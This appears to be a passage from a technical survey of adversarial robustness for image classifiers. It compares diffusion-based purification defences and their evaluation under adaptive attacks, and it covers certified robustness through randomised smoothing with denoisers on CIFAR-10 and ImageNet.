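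$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat{z}}{\sqrt{a_t}}, \qquad \|\hat{x}_0 - x_0\|^2 = \frac{1-a_t}{a_t}\,\|\hat{z}-z\|^2$$

At each noise level, the network is a denoising autoencoder whose training loss is MSE up to a constant factor, so its ideal output is the conditional mean.

To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and works backwards through the noising steps. At each step, the DDPM sampler moves slightly towards the current estimate of the clean image and then adds a little fresh noise. The DDIM sampler adds no fresh noise, so its result depends only on the starting noise, and it can take much larger steps.

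In 2022, Nie and colleagues turned diffusion models into a defence called DiffPure. It adds noise to the incoming image, normally up to step 100 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10, then runs the reverse steps from there instead of from pure noise and passes the result to the classifier. With the noise schedule used in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), 100 steps amount to noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels out of 255, nearly seven times as strong as the noise in MagNet's CIFAR-10 training.

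### Why noise should hide a perturbation

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a clean image. DiffPure's noise turns the clean and attacked images into two distributions of noisy images, which have the same shape and means that differ by $\sqrt{a_t}\,\delta$. Adding more noise brings the means closer together and widens both distributions. Once they overlap, the same noisy image could have come from either original, and the denoiser should produce a clean image because it has only learned to produce clean ones.

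Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, bound the total variation distance between the two clouds, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

$$D \le \sqrt{2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{8(1-a_t)}\right)}$$

The bound falls as the noise grows, but it is weak at DiffPure's usual setting. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels separates the centres by about ten standard deviations of the noise, and a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 separates them by about three. In both cases the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. As with MagNet, the noise has a larger L2 norm than the perturbation but is much weaker in the perturbation's direction. After 200 steps of noise, the first pair of centres is still nearly five standard deviations apart.

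This calculation assumes an observer who has the clean image. The denoiser doesn't have it and must distinguish the perturbation from all the ways in which real images differ, so noise may help at levels far below those that make the noised clean and perturbed images indistinguishable to that observer. Experiments are needed to measure how much it helps.

Too much noise destroys the image along with the perturbation. *NADD* (2026) calls this purification error and illustrates it with data that has two peaks, at −1 and 1. A value that starts at 1 can pick up so much noise that the reverse steps return it to −1. With Lee and Kim's schedule, 100 steps of noise push such a value past zero about once in 600 times, and 200 steps about once in 12. If the peaks belong to different classes, the classifier then gives a wrong answer even though nobody has attacked the image.

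The table shows the trade-off for DiffPure, with accuracies in percent. The CIFAR-10 results come from *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which allowed L-infinity changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The ImageNet results come from Kang and colleagues, who allowed up to 4.

| Data set | Steps of noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 92.4 | 42.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 120 | 91.0 | 44.5 |
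| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 87.9 | 49.0 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 71.9 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 68.8 | 24.6 |
| ImageNet | 150 | 67.8 | 28.1 |
| ImageNet | 200 | 65.6 | 26.8 |

Adding more noise always lowers clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rises at first but eventually falls, because a system can't resist attacks on images it already misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy began to fall after about 200 steps.

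### From 71% to 46%

DiffPure's first results on CIFAR-10 were far better than those of any earlier purifier. At an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels, its reported robust accuracy was 70.64% with a 28-layer classifier and 71.29% with a 70-layer one. The evaluation used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and included attempts to attack the purifier and the classifier together.

DiffPure's gradient was difficult to compute because the ordinary method stores the intermediate results of every pass through the network, and DiffPure makes about a hundred passes for each image. Kang and colleagues measured nearly 39 gigabytes of memory use for a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images at only 20 steps. The DiffPure paper therefore used the adjoint method, which avoids storing these results by solving a second equation backwards through the process. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but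 in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. Their attacker removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and computes the ordinary gradient of this shortened purifier. The gradient is exact for the shortened purifier, which differs slightly from the full one. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients but only 46.84% under PGD with surrogate gradients. Both attacks averaged over random draws (EOT). The type of attack also mattered, since accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack with surrogate gradients.

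Kang and colleagues found a way to differentiate the full process. Their attack stores only the image at each step and recomputes the step's internal results when the gradient reaches it, which reduced the memory for 1,000 steps to about 4 gigabytes. Besides causing misclassification, they designed the attack to push each image during denoising as far as possible from the image at the same noise level during noising. This supplies a useful gradient throughout the process, where the signal from the classifier alone might fade.

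Li, Sun and colleagues also used recomputation, but with plain PGD, using 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. Doubling the number of steps or draws didn't lower accuracy further. For DiffPure with 100 reverse steps, this attack needs 400,000 passes through the denoising network per image.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Gradient | 28-layer classifier | 70-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers | Adjoint | 70.6 | 71.3 |
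| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| Kang and colleagues | Full | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | Full | – | 45.8 |

All four rows used random subsets of 512 test images, though not necessarily the same 512. At this sample size the standard error is about two percentage points, so the results between 45.3% and 46.9% are indistinguishable. Li, Sun and colleagues used a different classifier from Lee and Kim, so their 45.8% is not a small improvement on Lee and Kim's 46.8%. The figure for a matching classifier is 51.1%. Groups that computed the gradient in different ways got similar results, which makes a true value well above 46% unlikely, although a better attack could still lower it.

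Results under other budgets are less settled. At an L2 budget of 0.5, with a 28-layer classifier, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 79.5% for DiffPure, while Kang and colleagues measured 64.1%.

### Staying close to the input

GDMP, which Wang and colleagues also published in 2022, adds guidance that steers the image towards the input at each reverse step, so the result keeps more of the original detail. One version of the guidance uses MSE, and the other uses SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is closer to human judgement. The guidance raises clean accuracy, but if the input contains a perturbation, it steers the image towards that too. Lee and Kim measured the effect on CIFAR-10.

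| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| MSE | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| SSIM | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

GDMP's reported accuracy of 75.6% fell to 24.1%. The version that preserved images best was the easiest to attack, as expected from the theory of denoisers. An evaluator who ran only BPDA would have missed this difference, because the three versions scored within two points of each other under that attack.

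BPDA uses the identity as the purifier's derivative. This approximation was good enough to break PixelDefend, but it is poor for diffusion purifiers because they add heavy noise and rebuild much of the image. When Lee and Kim tested DiffPure, it scored 81.5% under BPDA, 35 points more than under their own attack.

The length of the attack affects measured accuracy almost as much as its gradient does. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 41.0% accuracy for GDMP with MSE guidance, using 20 steps of PGD and 10 random draws per step. Li, Sun and colleagues measured 22.1% with 200 steps and 20 draws, close to Lee and Kim's figure. Liu and colleagues ran both settings themselves on DiffPure, and accuracy fell from 56.0% to 48.9% with the longer attack.

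### The comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the natural comparison because it gives up clean-only training in return for robustness to known attacks. Li, Sun and colleagues compared purifiers with classifiers that other groups had trained on L-infinity perturbations only. The strongest of these classifiers, released by Wang and colleagues in 2023, was also trained on about 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. All the systems below use a 70-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limits are 8 brightness levels for L-infinity, an L1 norm of 12 and an L2 norm of 1.

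| System | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier (2023) | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

DiffPure was 28 points worse than the adversarially trained classifier against the kind of perturbation that classifier had trained on, but more than 30 points better against the other two kinds. This is the best evidence that clean-only training generalises to unseen attacks, because DiffPure was not trained against any particular norm and the attacks took it fully into account. It is weaker evidence against adversarial training in general, because a defender could train on all three kinds of perturbation, and the comparison includes no classifier trained that way.

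ADBM fine-tunes the same diffusion model on attacked images, so that the reverse steps lead from a noisy attacked image to the clean original. This raised accuracy over the clean-only model by 5.5 points under the L-infinity attack used in training, and by 2.5 to 5.3 points under the others. Liu and colleagues made a similar change to their own diffusion purifier. In their control, further training on clean images left robust accuracy at 47.3%, while training on perturbations aimed at the classifier raised it to 51.5%.

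Using the clean-trained model better can help as much. Lee and Kim purified each image eight times, using heavier noise in the last two rounds. With a 28-layer classifier, this raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 55.8% and barely changed clean accuracy. A better diffusion model may help too. Under the 20-step attack, Liu and colleagues measured 47.3% accuracy with a basic model, 56.0% with the larger model used in DiffPure and 62.5% with the more recent EDM. All of these figures could fall under attacks that use more computation. The eight-round purifier is especially hard to assess because memory limits forced Lee and Kim to attack an approximation of it.

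Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2% with 100 steps of noise, and to 53.0% with 200 steps. Lee and Kim do not explain these results. A likely explanation is that the classifier had learned to handle small perturbations but not the changes the purifier makes.

On ImageNet, Lee and Kim reported 42.2% accuracy for their eight-round purifier and 39.1% for adversarial training at a budget of 4 brightness levels. However, they used only 20 attack steps there instead of 200. When Liu and colleagues lengthened their own ImageNet attack from 20 steps to 200 and doubled the random draws, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 35.3%. A loss a third that size would put Lee and Kim's purifier below adversarial training. The longer attack took Liu and colleagues about a week on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images, which explains why few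 groups run it.

Diffusion purifiers do much better when the attacker has no access to their gradients. Li, Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with three attacks that only query the model and one that computes perturbations on the undefended classifier. DiffPure kept between 91.5% and 93.0% accuracy, compared with 93.9% on clean images. The best adversarially trained classifier averaged 77.8% over the same four attacks. Part of this advantage probably comes from DiffPure's randomness, since an attacker who sends the same image twice can get two different answers.

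### Learned manifold or secret noise?

That randomness casts doubt on all the results so far. A diffusion purifier might resist attacks because it has learned the distribution of clean images, or because the attacker can't predict the noise it will draw. EOT averages the gradient over possible draws, but that average may not be the best attack direction for the draw the defender uses.

Liu and colleagues separated the two explanations by telling the attacker in advance which random noise the purifier would draw, without changing how much noise it added or how it removed it. They tested a DDPM version, which draws random noise both when noising the image and when denoising it, and a DDIM version, which draws it only when noising. When the attacker knew only the noise drawn during noising, the DDPM version kept much of its robustness and the DDIM version lost almost all of it. When the attacker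 knew every draw, the DDPM version also lost most of its robustness. Hoang and colleagues report final accuracies of 16.8% for DDPM and 4.98% for DDIM, down from 47.3% and 42.2% under the ordinary 20-step attack.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the loss along the path of each attack. It rose steeply in the direction an attacker who knew all the random draws would choose, but only moderately in the direction found with EOT. An adversarially trained classifier has a fairly flat loss in all directions. They conclude that diffusion purifiers work mostly by avoiding the most effective attack directions and have little ability to remove perturbations.

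A defender can object that a realistic attacker would not know the model's random draws, since fresh random numbers are the kind of secret that Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep. Liu and colleagues reply that an attacker might learn the seed of the random number generator. A careful defender can prevent that, so the 46% is the more relevant figure for a deployed system. The lower figures are more relevant to what clean-only training teaches, because an ordinary denoising autoencoder makes no random draws and so has none to hide from an attacker.

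Li, Sun and colleagues cut DiffPure's reverse process from 100 DDIM steps to one. With a single step, the output is just the estimate $\hat{x}_0$, so the whole defence consists of adding noise to the input and running a denoising autoencoder once. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy stayed at 41%. Most of the difference between DiffPure and MagNet must therefore come from a larger network, stronger training noise, or the fresh noise added when the defence is in use, rather than from working in many small steps. Liu and colleagues' DDIM result suggests that the fresh noise matters most.

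### Do purified images move closer to the originals?

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean ones. This contradicts another prediction of the manifold argument, that purification should bring them closer. The table gives the average distance from the clean image before and after purification, for PGD perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels. L-infinity distances are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and SSIM is 1 for identical images.

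| Sampler | L2 before | L2 after | L-infinity before | L-infinity after | SSIM before | SSIM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 | 3.64 | 0.031 | 0.316 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| DDPM, reverse steps only | 1.15 | 3.08 | 0.031 | 0.270 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.08 | 2.81 | 0.031 | 0.242 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

The image purified with DDPM was more than three times as far from the original as the attacked image was. Liu and Wei found the same pattern on ImageNet, with several other attacks, and with random noise in place of an attack.

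Part of this follows from what a diffusion model does. A single pass through an ideal denoiser outputs the mean $m$ of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. The full DDPM process instead outputs approximately a random member $x'$ of that set. If the true clean image $x$ is another independent draw from the set, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|x'-x\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|m-x\|^2$$

The sharp image is therefore further from the original image, on average, than the blurred one. It can still show the same truck with slightly different details, in which case the classifier may well label it correctly. The greater distance is evidence that purification does not recover the original image, but the image it returns can still be plausible.

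Liu and Wei also tested that weaker claim, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of features that a trained network extracts from them. Purification brought attacked images as a group closer to clean images. But across samplers and noise levels, the purifiers whose outputs were closest to clean images were not consistently the most robust, so similarity to clean data doesn't explain the differences in robustness.

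They found a better predictor by holding the noise fixed. They purified many slightly altered copies of an image using the same random draws. The copies had an average L2 distance of 1.00 from their centre before purification, and only 0.24 from their new centre afterwards. When they purified a single clean image repeatedly with fresh draws, the outputs spread to 3.28. By their measure, the purifier's noise influenced the output about 170 times as much as the changes to the input.

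A diffusion model shrinks differences between nearby inputs, and Liu and Wei report that purifiers that shrink them more are also more robust when the attacker knows the random draws. They trace the effect to the learned score, which pulls images together in directions off the manifold and leaves changes along it mostly intact. Alain and Bengio derived the same behaviour for denoising autoencoders with small noise. The fourfold shrinkage appears to describe random changes, because the average distance of 1.00 is exactly what uniform random changes of up to 8 brightness levels produce. It may therefore not hold for an attacker, who looks for the directions that shrink least.

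Liu and Wei combine the two explanations. They treat the measured robustness as the sum of the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise draws and the extra robustness when the attacker doesn't. For Liu and colleagues' DDPM purifier, the 47.3% splits into 16.8 points of the first kind and about 30 of the second. A longer attack of 200 steps lowered the total to 41.0%, which reduces the second part to about 24 points. On these figures, clean-only training contributes some of the robustness, but hiding the noise draws from the attacker contributes more.

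### A purifier without secrets

Hoang and colleagues designed PurSAMERE (2026) to avoid depending on randomness. It uses a clean-trained score model and looks near the input for an image that the model reconstructs well on average after adding noise. If $R(x)$ is this expected reconstruction error, the purified image solves

$$\min_{x}\; \max_{\|e\|_2 \le 1.5} R(x+e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{\text{in}}\|_2 \le \rho$$

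where $x_{\text{in}}$ is the input and $\rho$ limits how far the purifier may move it. The inner maximum guards against the false minima that errors in the learned score can create. An image at the bottom of a narrow dip has neighbours with a much higher error, so the search prefers broad, flat regions.

The search runs through 232 noise levels, from very strong to very faint. At each level it estimates the error from four noisy copies, steps to a nearby point where the error is higher, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to move the original point towards lower error. It then projects the result back to within $\rho$ of the input. The noisy copies come from a generator with fixed seeds, so the same input always gives the same output, and Hoang and colleagues let the attacker know the seeds. They also retrained the classifier on a mixture of clean images and purified clean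 images, so PurSAMERE is not simply added to an existing classifier, but its training still includes no adversarial examples.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent with a 28-layer classifier and an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels. The oblivious attack and BPDA each took 20 steps.

| Search radius $\rho$ | Clean | Oblivious attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
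| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

A larger radius lowers accuracy by 5.5 points on clean images and raises it by 21 points under BPDA. The three settings rank in the opposite order under the oblivious attack, which is another example of how misleading such tests can be for tuning a defence.

Hoang and colleagues also ran 200 steps of BPDA on 1,000 images with the largest radius, under the same three budgets as Li, Sun and colleagues. Accuracy was 67.9% under L-infinity, 66.9% under L1 and 63.9% under L2. If these numbers held up, PurSAMERE would come within three points of the 2023 adversarially trained classifier on the type of perturbation that classifier was trained against, and would be far ahead of it on the others. The results would also be the strongest evidence so far that a model of clean images can remove unseen perturbations without any secret.

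The tests do not establish that, because every adaptive attack relies on BPDA. Hoang and colleagues chose it because projections and the long search make the purifier hard to differentiate, and they report no attack with the full gradient. Lee and Kim found that moving from BPDA to better gradients lowered robust accuracy by 35 points for DiffPure and 52 for GDMP, and from 47.2% to zero for DISCO, a purifier that isn't based on diffusion. BPDA's use of the identity to approximate the purifier is also doubtful here, because the purifier may move an image by an L2 distance of 3, while a perturbation using the full L-infinity budget moves it by about 1.7 at most.

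PurSAMERE has the advantage over those purifiers of producing a fixed output for each input, so an attacker doesn't have to average over random draws. But a deterministic process can still obscure its gradient if it is long enough, as Defense-GAN's 200-step search did. Differentiating PurSAMERE would mean tracing 232 steps that each contain gradients, which would require second derivatives of the score network. Projections and clipping have usable derivatives almost everywhere, and recomputation like that used by Kang and colleagues could limit memory use. The attack would take a lot of computation but does not look impossible.

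Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE's results with 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure, which they wrongly label as BPDA results. Li, Sun and colleagues obtained those figures with full gradients, so PurSAMERE was tested against a weaker attack than the other two. Lee and Kim measured 81.5% for DiffPure under BPDA, which is higher than any of PurSAMERE's scores, but this comparison favours DiffPure because its attacker didn't know the random draws.

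## Guarantees proved by adding noise before denoising

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on a system's robust accuracy, whereas even a strong adaptive attack gives only an upper bound. The defender adds strong Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Because the defender controls the noise, a theorem can bound how far any small perturbation could shift the vote.

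### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that later work uses. Let $f$ be any classifier and let $z$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ on every pixel value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, P\left(f(x+z) = c\right)$$

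Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer $g(x)$ then stays the same under every perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, because 90% of such values fall below 1.28. With $s = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.32$. If the classifier improves so that $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius grows to 0.58.

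The proof looks for the classifier that would suit the attacker best. Noisy copies of $x$ form a round cloud centred on $x$, and a perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. The region of image space where $f$ answers A contains a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. That region loses the most when it is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, since the cloud then moves straight across the boundary. In this worst case, the share of class A falls to

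$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{s}\right)$$

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/s)$. This maximum equals class A's minimum share when $\|\delta\|_2 = R$, so any shorter perturbation leaves class A ahead. In the example above, class A keeps at least 68% of the vote under a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.2. The guarantee holds however the attacker found $\delta$, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

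The bound is exact for a linear classifier. In the earlier two-coordinate example with training noise of 0.1, the denoiser and classifier together would correctly label 99.2% of noisy copies of the point (1, 0) at the same noise level. The formula then gives a radius of 0.240, which is the distance to the decision boundary.

In practice, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then up to 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence. They replace $p_B$ with one minus that bound. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, the radius in the example shrinks from 0.32 to 0.31. The number of copies also limits the radius, which cannot exceed about $3.2s$ (0.8 when $s = 0.25$) even if all 10,000 agree.

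### Why added noise helps a clean-trained denoiser

Good accuracy under random noise does not by itself protect a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out that a linear classifier with a 1% error rate under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 must misclassify some point only 0.23 from the clean image, whereas the noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 5.54. They found that real image networks mostly follow the linear prediction, but errors can be much closer. For one photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246, and an attack found an error at 0.024.

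The smoothing formula also gives 0.23 for $p_A = 0.99$ and $s = 0.1$. This is a proven minimum distance to the nearest error for the majority vote, but only an estimate of that distance for a single classification.

The vote works with any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, $f(r(x+z))$. During training on clean images, the denoiser receives $x + z$. Under attack it receives $x + \delta + z$, which has the same noise centred on a slightly shifted image. MagNet added no fresh noise, and the perturbations that defeated it on CIFAR-10 were 18 times the standard deviation of its training noise. With $s = 0.25$ they would be only 1.8 times the standard deviation, and the theorem limits the effect of a shift that size.

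The added noise also keeps the input within the region covered by the denoiser's training examples. At $s = 0.25$, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are an L2 distance of about 13.9 from the original. A perturbation of 0.5 changes that distance by less than 0.01, so the attacked copies stay within the thin shell on which the denoiser trained.

DiffPure's measured robustness depended largely on hiding its noise. The smoothing theorem, by contrast, holds even if the attacker knows both networks and the noise level and can average over unlimited draws. The defender still needs fresh noise for each vote, because an attacker who knew the exact noise in a small vote could target those particular copies.

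### Denoised smoothing and its training loss

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, because a classifier trained only on clean images does badly under strong noise. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, training a separate one for each noise level. They write that the denoisers are meant to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender adds, not adversarial perturbations.

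The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that a system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Each entry uses the best noise level and training method for that radius. When the classifier was unknown, as with a commercial service, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using other classifiers as substitutes.

| System | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.25 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
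|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| With denoiser, classifier unknown | 45 | 20 | 13 | 48 | 31 | 12 |
| With denoiser, classifier known | 56 | 41 | 19 | 50 | 33 | 14 |
| Classifier trained on noisy images, no denoiser | 59 | 45 | 21 | 62 | 52 | 39 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the certified accuracy of the ordinary classifiers came from the denoiser. When the classifier was known, the results were close to those of a classifier trained on noise. On ImageNet, a large gap remained between the two.

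Salman and colleagues compared two training losses. One was MSE. The other, which they call the stability loss, rewards the denoiser when the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}\left(F(r(x+z)),\, f(x)\right)\right]$$

$F$ gives the classifier's probabilities for all classes, and the cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is small when the label $f(x)$ has a high probability. This is still clean-only training, but the denoiser now learns to preserve a particular classifier's labels instead of reproducing pixels.

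At a noise level of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, denoisers trained with the stability loss from the start certified more images than those trained with MSE. On ImageNet that training would have taken too much computation, so the team trained with MSE first and then fine-tuned with the stability loss. This worked better than MSE alone for every known classifier they tried. MSE worked better in one case, at small radii on CIFAR-10 with an unknown classifier and a noise level of 0.5.

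Longer training may explain part of the stability denoisers' advantage. On CIFAR-10, they were trained for 600 passes through the data, and the MSE denoisers for 90. On ImageNet, fine-tuning added 20 passes to the original five. Salman and colleagues do not report results for an MSE denoiser trained as long as the stability denoisers.

### A stock diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model trained to generate images. They selected the step at which the diffusion model's training noise matched the smoothing noise, and used the model's one-step estimate of the clean image. An ordinary classifier then labelled that estimate. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier was trained for robustness.

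On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% for the custom denoisers. The classifier was also much stronger than Salman's, so the gain is not due to the denoiser alone. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues also tried a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. It certified 55.7% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 41% for the earlier method and 63.0% for their classifier that had learned from a larger data set.

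They also tested whether it matters that diffusion models train on many noise levels. They trained several models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their training noise, then measured how accurately a fixed classifier labelled the denoised images. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Training noise | Tested at 0.25 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
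| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

When a denoiser trained at one noise level was used at another, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. In randomised smoothing, the defender sets the noise level, and an attacker with a small L2 budget cannot change it noticeably. Training on the full range of noise levels improved accuracy at every level, which helps explain why a stock diffusion model outperformed denoisers built for the task.

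The usual random reverse process gave sharper pictures than the one-step estimate, but the classifier recognised them less well. Carlini and colleagues found that the extra steps add details that were not in the original. *DiffSmooth* (2023) treats the single step as an approximation to the mean of the full process's outputs, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that further random steps add variance. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids this problem. With the CIFAR-10-only classifier and noise of 1.0, it raised accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 passes through the denoiser for each noisy copy.

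### Recent certified results

The stock diffusion model was weakest at large radii. It certified 13.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3, about seven points less than the best earlier methods. Carlini and colleagues suspected that under very strong noise the denoiser produces features of the wrong class. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images but left out those that no longer showed their original class. At a radius of 2, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 29.5% to 39.4%.

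Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, started from the denoiser's errors. If its estimate of the noise is $\hat{z}$ instead of the true $z$, measured in units of the noise level, the classifier receives

$$x + s\,(z - \hat{z})$$

which can differ from anything in the classifier's training data. The team searched for noise whose removal would mislead the classifier most, and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

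| System | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, fine-tuned with random noise | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, fine-tuned with chosen noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The last two rows come from only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The improvement over the stock system at a radius of 3 is large enough to be convincing, but the three-point lead at 0.5 could be due to chance. The best row also departs from clean-only training, because its classifier was trained on noise chosen to fool it, although its denoiser was trained only on random noise. Jang's group likewise used adversarial examples to fine-tune their classifier.

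*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network, with no separate denoiser, to give similar internal representations to versions of the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tunes it to output class labels. It reports certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than the diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. A model trained on random noise can therefore support strong guarantees without outputting a restored image.

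### What the guarantee costs

Larger radii require stronger noise, which hides details the classifier needs. Carlini and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier with a clean accuracy of 88.6%. Smoothing reduced this to 82.8% at noise of 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. Noise of 0.25 preserved the most accuracy, but with it the method certified no predictions at a radius of 1.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The guarantee holds only within the radius where both the chosen noise level and the class label are certain to stay the same. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system certified 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. The stock diffusion method certified 64.4% at 0.5 with one fixed noise level and 24.0% at 2.0 with another. The new system performs well over a wider range of radii than either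 fixed level, but it did not beat the better fixed level at any radius tested on ImageNet.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes for a single ImageNet image with DensePure, a method that runs the diffusion process in several steps and takes extra votes. Prediction alone needs fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, but for 12% of images the vote was too close to give an answer. An attacker can force the system to withhold an answer, even inside the certified radius, by making the vote nearly a tie.

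The certificate is computed from a sample of noisy copies, so it also has a chance of being wrong, usually at most 0.1%. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses and develops networks with deterministic guarantees instead.

### Which perturbations the radius covers

An L2 radius offers little protection against faint changes to every pixel. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) converts a certified L2 radius to an L-infinity radius by dividing it by the square root of the number of pixel values. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of 2.3 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, but only a third of a level on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph.

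A system needs an L2 radius of 1.74 to cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels. At 1.75, Sun and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 7.3% for the stock diffusion method and 8.8% for their own. A program that labelled every image "truck" would score 10%, because its answer never changes and a tenth of the images are trucks. The usual ImageNet budget of 4 levels requires a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table above. The certified systems may withstand many of these attacks, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

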